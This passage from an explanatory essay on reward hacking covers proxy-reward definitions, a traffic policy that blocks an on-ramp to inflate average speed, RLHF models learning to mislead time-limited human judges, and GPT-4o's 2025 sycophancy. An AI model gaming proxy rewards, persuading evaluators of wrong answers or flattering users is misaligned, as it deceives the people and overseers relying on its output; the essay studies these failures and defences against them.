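Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic gives a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms gives a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot always cleans the same rooms. It becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, gives an average of 0.5 for both rewards, while always cleaning just the kitchen gives a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1.

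Skalse and colleagues prove that the same happens in general. When policies can randomise freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Almost every realistic proxy is therefore hackable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that we cannot infer from hackability in this sense whether a policy trained on the proxy will do well or badly.

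Laidlaw and colleagues use the base policy both to separate reasonable proxies from bad ones and to set the threshold below which a result counts as a failure. The definition has to exclude bad proxies because training on −V, for example, would lower V without being what people mean by reward hacking.

Their definitions rely on the *occupancy measure* μ_π(s, a), which is the share of time that a policy π spends in situation s taking action a, with later steps counting for less. J(π, V) is the average of V(s, a) over this distribution. U is an *r-correlated proxy* if, under the base policy's occupancy measure,

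average of [(U − J(π_base, U)) / σ_U] × [(V − J(π_base, V)) / σ_V] = r, with r > 0,

where σ_U and σ_V are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, calculated over what the base policy does. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy π optimised for U has

J(π, V) < J(π_base, V).

The proxy is hackable in this second sense if a policy with the highest possible proxy reward meets that condition.

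A proxy can satisfy the first definition and still be badly wrong in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches. Learned rewards can satisfy this definition too. If a reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most 20% of the variance of the true reward, its correlation with the true reward on that behaviour is at least 0.8.

The definition of reward hacking requires the true reward to fall, whatever the cause, so it covers both causal and extremal failures. In the constructed example with three kinds of answer, filtering for ten approvals reduced the share of correct answers from 49% to 46%. That would count as reward hacking, although filtering does not cause causal Goodhart. But the definition leaves out the simplest case of causal Goodhart, moving X alone in Jenner's pair, because Y stays as it was under the base distribution.

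### The blocked on-ramp

In the traffic simulator, a trained policy controls some of the cars on a highway and an on-ramp, and the rest imitate human drivers. The true reward is the negative of the average commute time, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. The base policy is a network that Laidlaw and colleagues trained to imitate a standard model of human driving. Under this policy, higher average speeds correlate with shorter commutes.

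When trained on average speed alone, the policy stopped one of its cars on the ramp and kept it there. The cars behind it could not join the highway, so traffic there no longer had to slow down for them. Average speed rose, but the commutes of the cars on the ramp grew without limit.

Suppose that 30 cars are on the highway and 10 are on the ramp, all moving at 15 metres per second. If the ramp cars stop and the highway cars speed up to 25, the average speed rises to 18.75, but a quarter of the cars never arrive.

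*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), which introduced the traffic, epidemic and insulin tests, calls this an *ontological* error, because speed and commute time are different ways to measure congestion. It distinguishes this from *misweighting*, where the proxy includes the right quantities but weights them wrongly, and from errors of *scope*. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on highways might push congestion onto local streets. According to Skalse and colleagues, five of the nine proxies in that work led to reward hacking.

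The on-ramp failure is causal Goodhart. Among human drivers, light traffic causes both high speeds and short commutes. The trained car instead raised the average speed by keeping other cars from merging, which made some commutes longer. Garrabrant's test gives the same result. If we picked the fastest of 1,000 periods of human driving, we would probably find a quiet road, since human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. The speed need not be unusual either, because human drivers could also average 18.75 metres per second on a quiet road, and everyone would arrive sooner.

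The failure is also partly extremal. Laidlaw and colleagues emphasise that the blocked ramp is far outside the base policy's usual behaviour, and a filter with enough samples might find a run in which a car happened to block it. But the correlation failed because of how the car raised the average speed, not because the speed was too high.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested four other settings:

- **Epidemic.** A policy sets the level of lockdown in a simulation of COVID-19. The proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions. The base policy imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used.
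- **Insulin.** A policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is a standard measure of health risk, but the proxy gives priority to the cost of the insulin.
- **Gridworld.** A robot waters tomatoes on a small grid. If it stands in a sprinkler, all the tomatoes appear to be watered, and it gets a high proxy reward for nothing. This is an intervention on the metric itself, like the teacher who changes the grades.
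- **Language model.** A model with 1.4 billion parameters trains on the scores of a reward model with 70 million. A reward model with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward.

In all five settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy without a penalty pushed the true reward well below the base policy's.

### A guarantee close to the base policy

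Laidlaw and colleagues' main theorem limits how much harm a policy can do if it stays near the base policy. For any r-correlated proxy,

[J(π, V) − J(π_base, V)] / σ_V ≥ (1/r) × { [J(π, U) − J(π_base, U)] / σ_U − √((1 − r²) χ²) }.

The left side is the gain in true reward, measured in standard deviations. On the right, the first term in the braces is the gain in proxy reward, also in standard deviations. The second term is a deduction for moving away from the base policy. It is larger when the correlation r is weaker and when the *χ² divergence* between the two occupancy measures is greater:

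χ² = (average of μ_π(s, a) / μ_base(s, a) under the new policy) − 1.

This is 0 if the policies behave identically, and 1 if the things the new policy does are, on average, twice as common as under the base policy. The theorem applies only if the new policy never does anything that has zero probability under the base policy.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 10, the lower bound is (1 − 1.90) / 0.8 = −1.12, so the theorem does not guarantee any gain.

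The proof measures the proxy reward U and the true reward V in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The remainder U − rV is the part of the proxy that does not follow the true reward. Under the base policy, it has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can move the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the base policy. So the remainder can account for at most √((1 − r²) χ²) of the gain in proxy reward, and the rest must come from a rise in the true reward.

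A weaker correlation lowers the maximum guaranteed gain, despite the factor 1/r. The proxy can rise by at most √χ² standard deviations, so the guaranteed gain cannot exceed √χ² × (1 − √(1 − r²)) / r. When χ² is 1, this limit is 0.5 for a correlation of 0.8 and 0.21 for a correlation of 0.4.

In Jenner's pair, the χ² divergence depends strongly on how training raises the score. Raising the average X by 1 through reweighting, as the KL-penalised optimum does, gives a χ² of 1.7. The theorem guarantees a gain in Y of 0.27, and the real gain is 0.8. Raising X alone by the same amount gives a χ² of 15.1, the theorem guarantees no gain, and Y does not change. A χ² penalty therefore discourages the causal failure without using any information about which variable causes which.

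However, the guarantee is weak when optimisation is strong. For reweighting in this pair, it disappears when X has risen by about 1.3. At the 3.24 used in the earlier comparisons, χ² is about 36,000, and the theorem guarantees only that Y has not fallen by more than about 139 standard deviations, whereas Y has actually risen by 2.59.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the theorem into a training objective by subtracting λ√χ² from the average proxy reward, with λ = σ_U √(1 − r²). If the right side of the inequality is above zero, the true reward has improved. But they prove that in some environments the right side can never be above zero, even though a policy exists that improves both rewards. Maximising the guarantee there would return the base policy, which avoids reward hacking but doesn't improve the true reward.

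Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a sharper guarantee by finding the worst true reward that still has a correlation of r with the proxy. If the proxy has gained g standard deviations, the true reward must gain at least

r·g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

With r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 1, this gives 0.8 instead of 0.5. This is the smallest χ² that the proxy gain allows, and it occurs only if the policy shifted towards each action in proportion to its proxy reward, so the true reward rises at the base rate. With χ² = 10, the result is −1, so an increase in true reward is still not guaranteed.

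### Why the choice of divergence matters

The usual penalty in RLHF compares the policy's action probabilities with the base policy's in each situation. It can be small even when the two policies lead to very different states. In the insulin simulator, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at every dose to save money. The shortfall accumulates, and the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the occupancy measure counts these unusual glucose levels directly.

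For example, suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance at each step of entering a harmful state that it cannot leave, and training raises this chance to 0.2%. The KL divergence between the two sets of action probabilities is only about 0.0004 nats per step, but the chance of being in the harmful state after 1,000 steps rises from 63% to 86%. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no action penalty in a broad class that includes KL and χ² is guaranteed to prevent reward hacking in every environment.

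The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that receives one prompt and writes one answer, because the answer does not affect which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the approaches to differ once developers trained models on multi-turn conversations or tool use.

The other choice is between χ² and KL. If a policy makes an answer 1,000 times as likely as before, that answer contributes 999 to the average that defines χ², but only about 6.9 (ln 1,000) to the average that defines KL, because KL uses the logarithm of the probability ratio. Like the Rényi penalties described earlier, χ² is therefore much better than KL at preventing the rare, extreme outputs that cause catastrophic Goodhart.

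### Results in the five settings

A policy's occupancy measure is hard to calculate exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network, a *discriminator*, to distinguish the trained policy's behaviour from the base policy's. They used its output to estimate how much more common each situation had become. They compared KL and χ² penalties on actions, on situations, and on the two together. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher (or less negative) is better.

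| Setting | Base policy | Trained on proxy, no penalty | Trained on proxy, best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 (χ²) | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 (KL) | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 (χ²) | −43.4 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 (χ²) | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 (χ²) | – |

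In the traffic and insulin simulations, the best penalised policy improved on the base policy by about 85% as much as a policy trained on the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, it improved by only 21% as much. A penalty can keep a policy from exploiting the absence of political cost from the proxy reward, but it can't supply the missing information about that cost.

Penalties on the occupancy measure did best in all four settings where they differ from penalties on actions, but their advantage varied. In the insulin simulator, the best action penalty gave −73.4, slightly worse than the base policy. In traffic, it gave −1.29, nearly as good as the best occupancy penalty, perhaps because stopping forever on an on-ramp is already an unusual action. The traffic result is therefore weak evidence for using occupancy penalties, which are more complicated.

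For the language model, the difference between χ² and KL was small. The best χ² penalty reached 16.94 and the best KL penalty 16.81, a gap smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with the base model's, the median win rate was 52.8% with χ² and 51.5% with KL. More importantly, χ² was more reliable. All five χ² runs had win rates between 52% and 54%, but one KL run fell to 12%. The χ² penalty also improved on the base model at five of the weights tested, which spanned a hundredfold range, while KL did so at only two.

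Even this comparison uses a reward model as the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train the language model directly on it because they found that enough optimisation could exploit that reward model too.

All the penalised results in the table use the best penalty weight, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose by looking at the true reward. A developer could not do this, and the wrong weight can give much worse results. In traffic, the best policy used a χ² penalty on situations and actions. With half the penalty weight, the median was still −1.35 thousand, but the standard deviation across runs was 30 thousand, so some runs must have failed badly. With a quarter of the weight, the median fell to −54 thousand.

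The weight given by the theorem depends on r, which the developer does not know either. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r and chose the one whose policy had the best worst-case reward, which they could do without the true reward. They also found that some policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method still reached situations that the base policy never reaches, where the theorem does not apply. The discriminator had received too little training to detect all of these situations. Training it for longer reduced the problem, and optimising against the worst-case reward improved the guarantee further in most of the tests.

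### Repairing the proxy

Instead of limiting how far a policy can exploit a faulty proxy, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, try to correct the proxy itself. Their method keeps the designer's original reward and learns a correction to add to it:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect some of its runs and some from a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers.
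3. Ask which run in each pair is better.
4. Adjust the correction to fit these preferences, and repeat.

When the proxy ranks a pair of runs wrongly, the method could correct it by raising the reward of the better run or lowering the reward of the worse one, and the preferences alone do not determine which. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two terms to the usual preference loss to settle this. One discourages corrections to pairs that the original proxy ranks correctly. The other discourages changes to the better run in pairs that it ranks wrongly, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of worse runs. Both terms fade over time, in case the proxy's errors are of another kind.

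This method suits causal failures because its comparisons include behaviour that appears only after training. Before anyone trained a policy on average speed, there were no runs with a permanently blocked ramp, so comparisons between human drivers could not have shown that the proxy would reward blocking the ramp. In the epidemic simulator, the policy trained on the original proxy kept strict restrictions even when infections were low, and comparisons with the reference policy could reveal the harm this caused.

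Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in the traffic, epidemic, insulin and gridworld settings, with three training runs for each. It matched or outperformed every alternative, including Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties and methods that learn a whole reward from preferences, though its advantage in traffic was not consistently statistically significant. Policies trained on the repaired reward also outperformed the reference policy in every setting. In the insulin simulator, much longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse again, so the repair had not removed every error that optimisation could exploit.

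They also prove that, under certain conditions, once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This rules out reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, with the reference policy as the base. The result meets Skalse and colleagues' stricter condition only for those two policies, not for all the others the agent could follow. The proof assumes noiseless preferences based on how far each run falls short of the best possible behaviour, whereas the experiments used noisy preferences based on total reward.

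In the experiments, a program generated the preferences from the true reward, and no people judged the runs. Apart from some random noise, the preferences therefore always reflected problems such as a blocked ramp or a neglected patient. The experiments do not test how well the method works when raters are mistaken.

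## Human approval and correct answers

In the simulators, a formula supplied the true value, and in most of the language model experiments, a second reward model did. Neither method tests the problem that davidad raised under Shlegeris's post, which is the gap between a person's click of approval and the verdict of a research group with unlimited time (the second and third of his three judgements). Measuring that gap requires real people judging answers quickly, on questions that others have already answered more carefully.

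### Judges with three or ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported an experiment of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They too distinguished three rewards: the one the model trains on, the judgement of a person with limited time, and correctness.

The first task was reading comprehension. Each question was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, and three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

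Thirty-five native English speakers, hired through a freelancing site, judged the answers in the reading task. They had the passage and three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

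Wen and colleagues trained the reading model on two reward models. One had learned from people's evaluations of arguments about such questions, and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, the reward was one point if the program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that judges mostly relied on a few simple tests. This reward correlated at 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between judges (0.63).

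| Training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. The judges didn't make less effort either, since they used the full three minutes for both reading models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

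About half of the answers in the reading task were correct, so the judges' error rate was roughly 50% minus half the gap between their approval rates for right and wrong answers. Training on the task-specific reward moved this gap from about 14 percentage points in favour of right answers to about 17 in favour of wrong ones. With the general reward, the gap shrank from about 18 points to 4. These are rough estimates, but they show what davidad's third step predicts, with people as the judges. Approval was a weak sign of correctness before training, and afterwards it was either misleading or almost uninformative.

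As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models gave more correct answers, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and judges accepted their wrong answers much less often than those of the models in the table. The harm therefore came from the imperfect reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

### Stories cut short

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll read the code behind the experiment and found that it cut each story in the reading task to 482 tokens before passing it to the model. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough to answer the questions. By its ratings, 86% to 88% of the examples did not. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but no part of the story.

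A model in this position can't learn to answer correctly more often by reading better, and its reward model couldn't detect any improvement if it did. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then re-ran the task with the general reward model and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Correct answers rose from 49% to 72% during training. They had also switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering, so they ran another test that kept these changes but cut the stories again. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on the full stories.

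The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the stories were left out intentionally, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other information to check an argument against, which seems right. The published description of the experiment did not mention the omission.

The critique changes what we can infer about ordinary RLHF, but it doesn't overturn the measurements showing that judges got worse at assessing the trained model's answers. With the shortened stories, training could improve the answers' polish much more easily than their correctness, so the score had to rise mainly through persuasion. With the full stories, training did make more answers correct. But Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so we don't know whether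 judges would also have approved more of the remaining wrong answers.

### Would a filter have done better?

Wen and colleagues did not compare training with filtering at equal approval, but we can work out part of the answer for the programming task from its reward. A correct program passes every test, including the two simple ones. Discarding every program that fails either simple test therefore removes only incorrect programs, so a larger share of the remaining programs must be correct. For example, if a model solved a problem in 35% of its attempts and passed both simple tests in 50%, then 70% of the remaining programs would be correct.

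Every program that passes the filter also has the highest possible training reward, so the filter matches or exceeds the trained model on the proxy wherever the untrained model can pass both tests. Yet training on this same reward barely increased correctness. This is the best evidence so far for davidad's claim. The model learned to pass the simple tests in a way that did not make its programs correct, while selection would have preserved the correlation between passing the tests and being correct. Chandna and colleagues found that the code also truncated about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, but a filter would have improved correctness under the same limits.

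This argument doesn't establish the size of the gain, which depends on how many of the untrained model's programs fail a simple test. The filter also wouldn't have stopped the judges from approving wrong programs. The wrong programs that survive it pass simple tests, so judges who mostly write simple tests would approve many of them.

The question remains open for the reading task. A reward model without access to the story can only select the argument that sounds best, and such arguments may not be right more often. Researchers could settle the question by drawing several answers from the untrained model, keeping the one with the highest score, and increasing the number of draws until judges approved these answers as often as they approved the trained model's. This might not take many draws, because training raised approval by less than ten points.

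### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can also collect approval directly from users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honest advice. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

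OpenAI published a more detailed account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company said it trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

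Tests before the release gave a mostly favourable picture:

- *Offline tests*, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- In *A/B tests*, a small number of users tried the new model, and they seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

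OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. After two days of monitoring, it concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

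The A/B tests were weak evidence because they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage, which partly repeated the signal the model had just trained on. A model that had learned to get a thumbs-up without giving better advice would still have done well on them. The expert testers' impressions were not part of the training signal, and they were the only evidence before release that correctly suggested a problem.

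The model's behaviour changed after OpenAI changed the reward, so it is plausible that the reward was responsible. But OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part". It did not report training the model with the thumbs signal alone, or with everything except that signal. Going back to the earlier version undid all the changes at once, so it doesn't separate their effects either.

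Even if the thumbs signal was the cause, the failure might not be causal Goodhart. OpenAI noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. If agreeable answers already got more thumbs-up before the update, a filter that selected answers by predicted thumbs-up would have favoured them too. OpenAI's account does not compare the update with such a filter.

### When selection also increases sycophancy

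Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Take a question in which the user has stated a false belief. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't. For the optimum of training with a KL penalty, the change in the share of agreeing answers is

Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z,

and for best-of-n it is

n × Cov(g, tⁿ⁻¹),

where Cov is the covariance among the base model's answers and t is an answer's rank by score. Both formulas depend on whether agreeing answers are over-represented among the base model's high scorers. If they are, both methods make the model more sycophantic.

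Suppose the base model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing answers always score one point higher. At β = 1, the optimal policy agrees 40% of the time. If the base model agrees only 1% of the time, the optimal policy agrees 2.7% of the time. When the base model gives the correct answer high probability, the reward therefore has few agreeing answers to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real rewards favour agreement. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each factual question, then scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-n selection made answers more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. A model also became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

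So the reward models' preference for agreement is enough to produce sycophancy without changing a model's weights. The two methods did not reach the same score in the experiment, so training may still have a separate effect. The 30% to 40% figure is also uncertain for ordinary use, because the researchers instructed the model to agree or to correct, and it might answer differently without those instructions.

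Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that raters may reward agreement because those who share the user's mistake prefer an answer that repeats it. They expect this to happen most often when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. This fits the GPT-4o episode, since the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT come from the people who wrote the prompts, whereas hired labellers usually judge answers to someone else's prompts.

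### Sycophancy before and after preference training

If training on approval created sycophancy, models should become sycophantic during preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested this with multiple-choice questions on 13 versions of open models from five families. These were base models, models after supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimisation, and final releases.

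They found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. The first is deference to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model already deferred in this way, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger known to be unreliable.

Counting changed answers can hide this deference. Yao and colleagues measured the model's lead, in log-odds, for its own answer over the suggested one, and how much the claim reduced it. The answer can switch to the suggested one only if the claim removes the whole lead. A claim that removes 2 points overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 5. Later training made the models' leads two to twenty times as large, so they changed their answers less often, even though in most model families the claim shifted the log-odds at least as much as before.

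The second kind is giving up a correct answer when the user objects. After the model answered, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or suggesting another answer. The base models mostly kept their answers, and almost always kept the ones they held most firmly. Every later version gave up its answers more often than its base model. Even on the fifth of questions with the most firmly held answers, the released models gave up between 6% and 52% of their correct answers.

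Base models rarely behave like this, so a filter on their outputs would have had little of it to select. Training instead changed how the models produced answers. But the behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before the models were rewarded for approval, so training on approval is not its only source. The preference stage then made it less common in the Tülu-3 family, while in the OLMo-2 family it became more common at every stage.

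The study measured only the letter each model chose, and its main tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so results may differ for longer answers and larger models. Other models also show a different pattern. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that sycophancy emerged in OLMo-3 at the preference stage. In their tests, six other training methods that learn from both good and bad examples all produced at least as much sycophancy as direct preference optimisation.

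In that case, the sycophancy came from a teacher model and passed to the new model through preference data that looked neutral. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect. So even when sycophancy appears during preference training, human approval may not be the immediate cause.

### Keeping human judgement out of the target

Shlegeris wrote that he knew of no compelling alternative to training a model on a reward signal, since this is basically all of machine learning. Davidad answered that the worry was about human feedback, not rewards in general. He wanted some separation between what a model optimises and the human judgement of whether a result looks good. He compared this to financial modelling, where developers hold out some historical data to test the model on cases it has not trained on. He argued that optimisation with free access to the judgement used in the final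 assessment has far more opportunity to exploit that judgement's mistakes.

Robert Kirk, another commenter, replied that davidad had not said what the model should optimise instead. Davidad then proposed optimising for success at formally specified goals inside a simulation of the real world. People would look at what happened in the simulation and write better goals if they disliked it. The training itself would not push the model to make their assessments wrong.

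Kirk objected that achieving the formal goals isn't very useful if they leave out most of what people care about, and that nobody knows how to write goals that include it. He also pointed out that some pressure remains, because people would keep searching until they found goals whose results looked good to them. He added that more distance from human judgement might be a drawback if it made it harder to get models to do what people want.

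Some optimisation pressure remains, but it is limited. If people try 100 sets of goals and keep the one with the best-looking result, that is best-of-100 selection. It stays within 3.6 nats of a random choice and cannot produce causal Goodhart, although people can still choose a result because it looks better than it is. Kirk's first objection is harder to answer. Davidad said he was only trying to show that an alternative existed, not that his approach was practical.

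When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness and kept human approval only as a test, judges made far fewer of the new mistakes, which supports davidad. But they could train on correctness only because they had an answer key, which is Kirk's point. Keeping *particular* people out of training is not enough. The judges in the main experiment had taken no part in training, and the models still misled them because the judges shared weaknesses with the people or tests behind the reward. Similarly, held-out data protects a financial model only against errors that the held-out data does not share.

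A later commenter, RogerDearnaley, suggested applying the reward to text that the model did not write, such as its original training data or answers from people and weaker models, so that a very capable model could not persuade the raters. He saw expense as the drawback, because developers would probably need more feedback if it were spread over many texts unlike the model's own answers.

### Overseers with assistance

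Shlegeris preferred to improve the overseer. He thought the best current plans would give human overseers help from AI and other software, and have a separate team look for inputs on which the model behaves badly. In davidad's terms, this is meant to make the click match the research group's verdict more closely. The assisted judgement would still be the training target, so a model could learn to exploit any remaining mistakes.

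Evidence on whether assistance reduces errors is mixed. Wen and colleagues cite several experiments with *debate*, in which AI systems or people argue for opposing answers and a judge decides. Parrish and colleagues (2022) reported that two-turn debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped people supervise unreliable experts, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that AI-written criticism helped people catch bugs in code.

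Ordinary mistakes are easier to find than those that remain after a model has been trained to win the judge's approval. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most work on helping human judges had not tested that help on subtle, misleading errors. They named one exception, Saunders and colleagues' 2022 study of AI-written criticism.

The programming task was a small test of whether software can help human judges. The judges could run the programs, but they still made more mistakes after the model had been trained. Simple tests did not help much against a model trained to pass them. An assistant that proposed unusual inputs might have helped more, at least until its suggestions became part of the reward.

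Giving evaluators more time might also help. JanB, another commenter, argued that if RLHF needed fewer judgements, experts with plenty of time could provide them all. He expected this to work at least as well as several rounds of debate judged by ordinary people in a hurry. Shlegeris had similarly argued that developers would be much better off if they needed thousands of judgements from their best labellers instead of millions. Wen and colleagues' reading model was trained on 8,525 questions. Judging each one once for three minutes would take about 426 hours, while spending an hour on each would take more than four years of full-time work.
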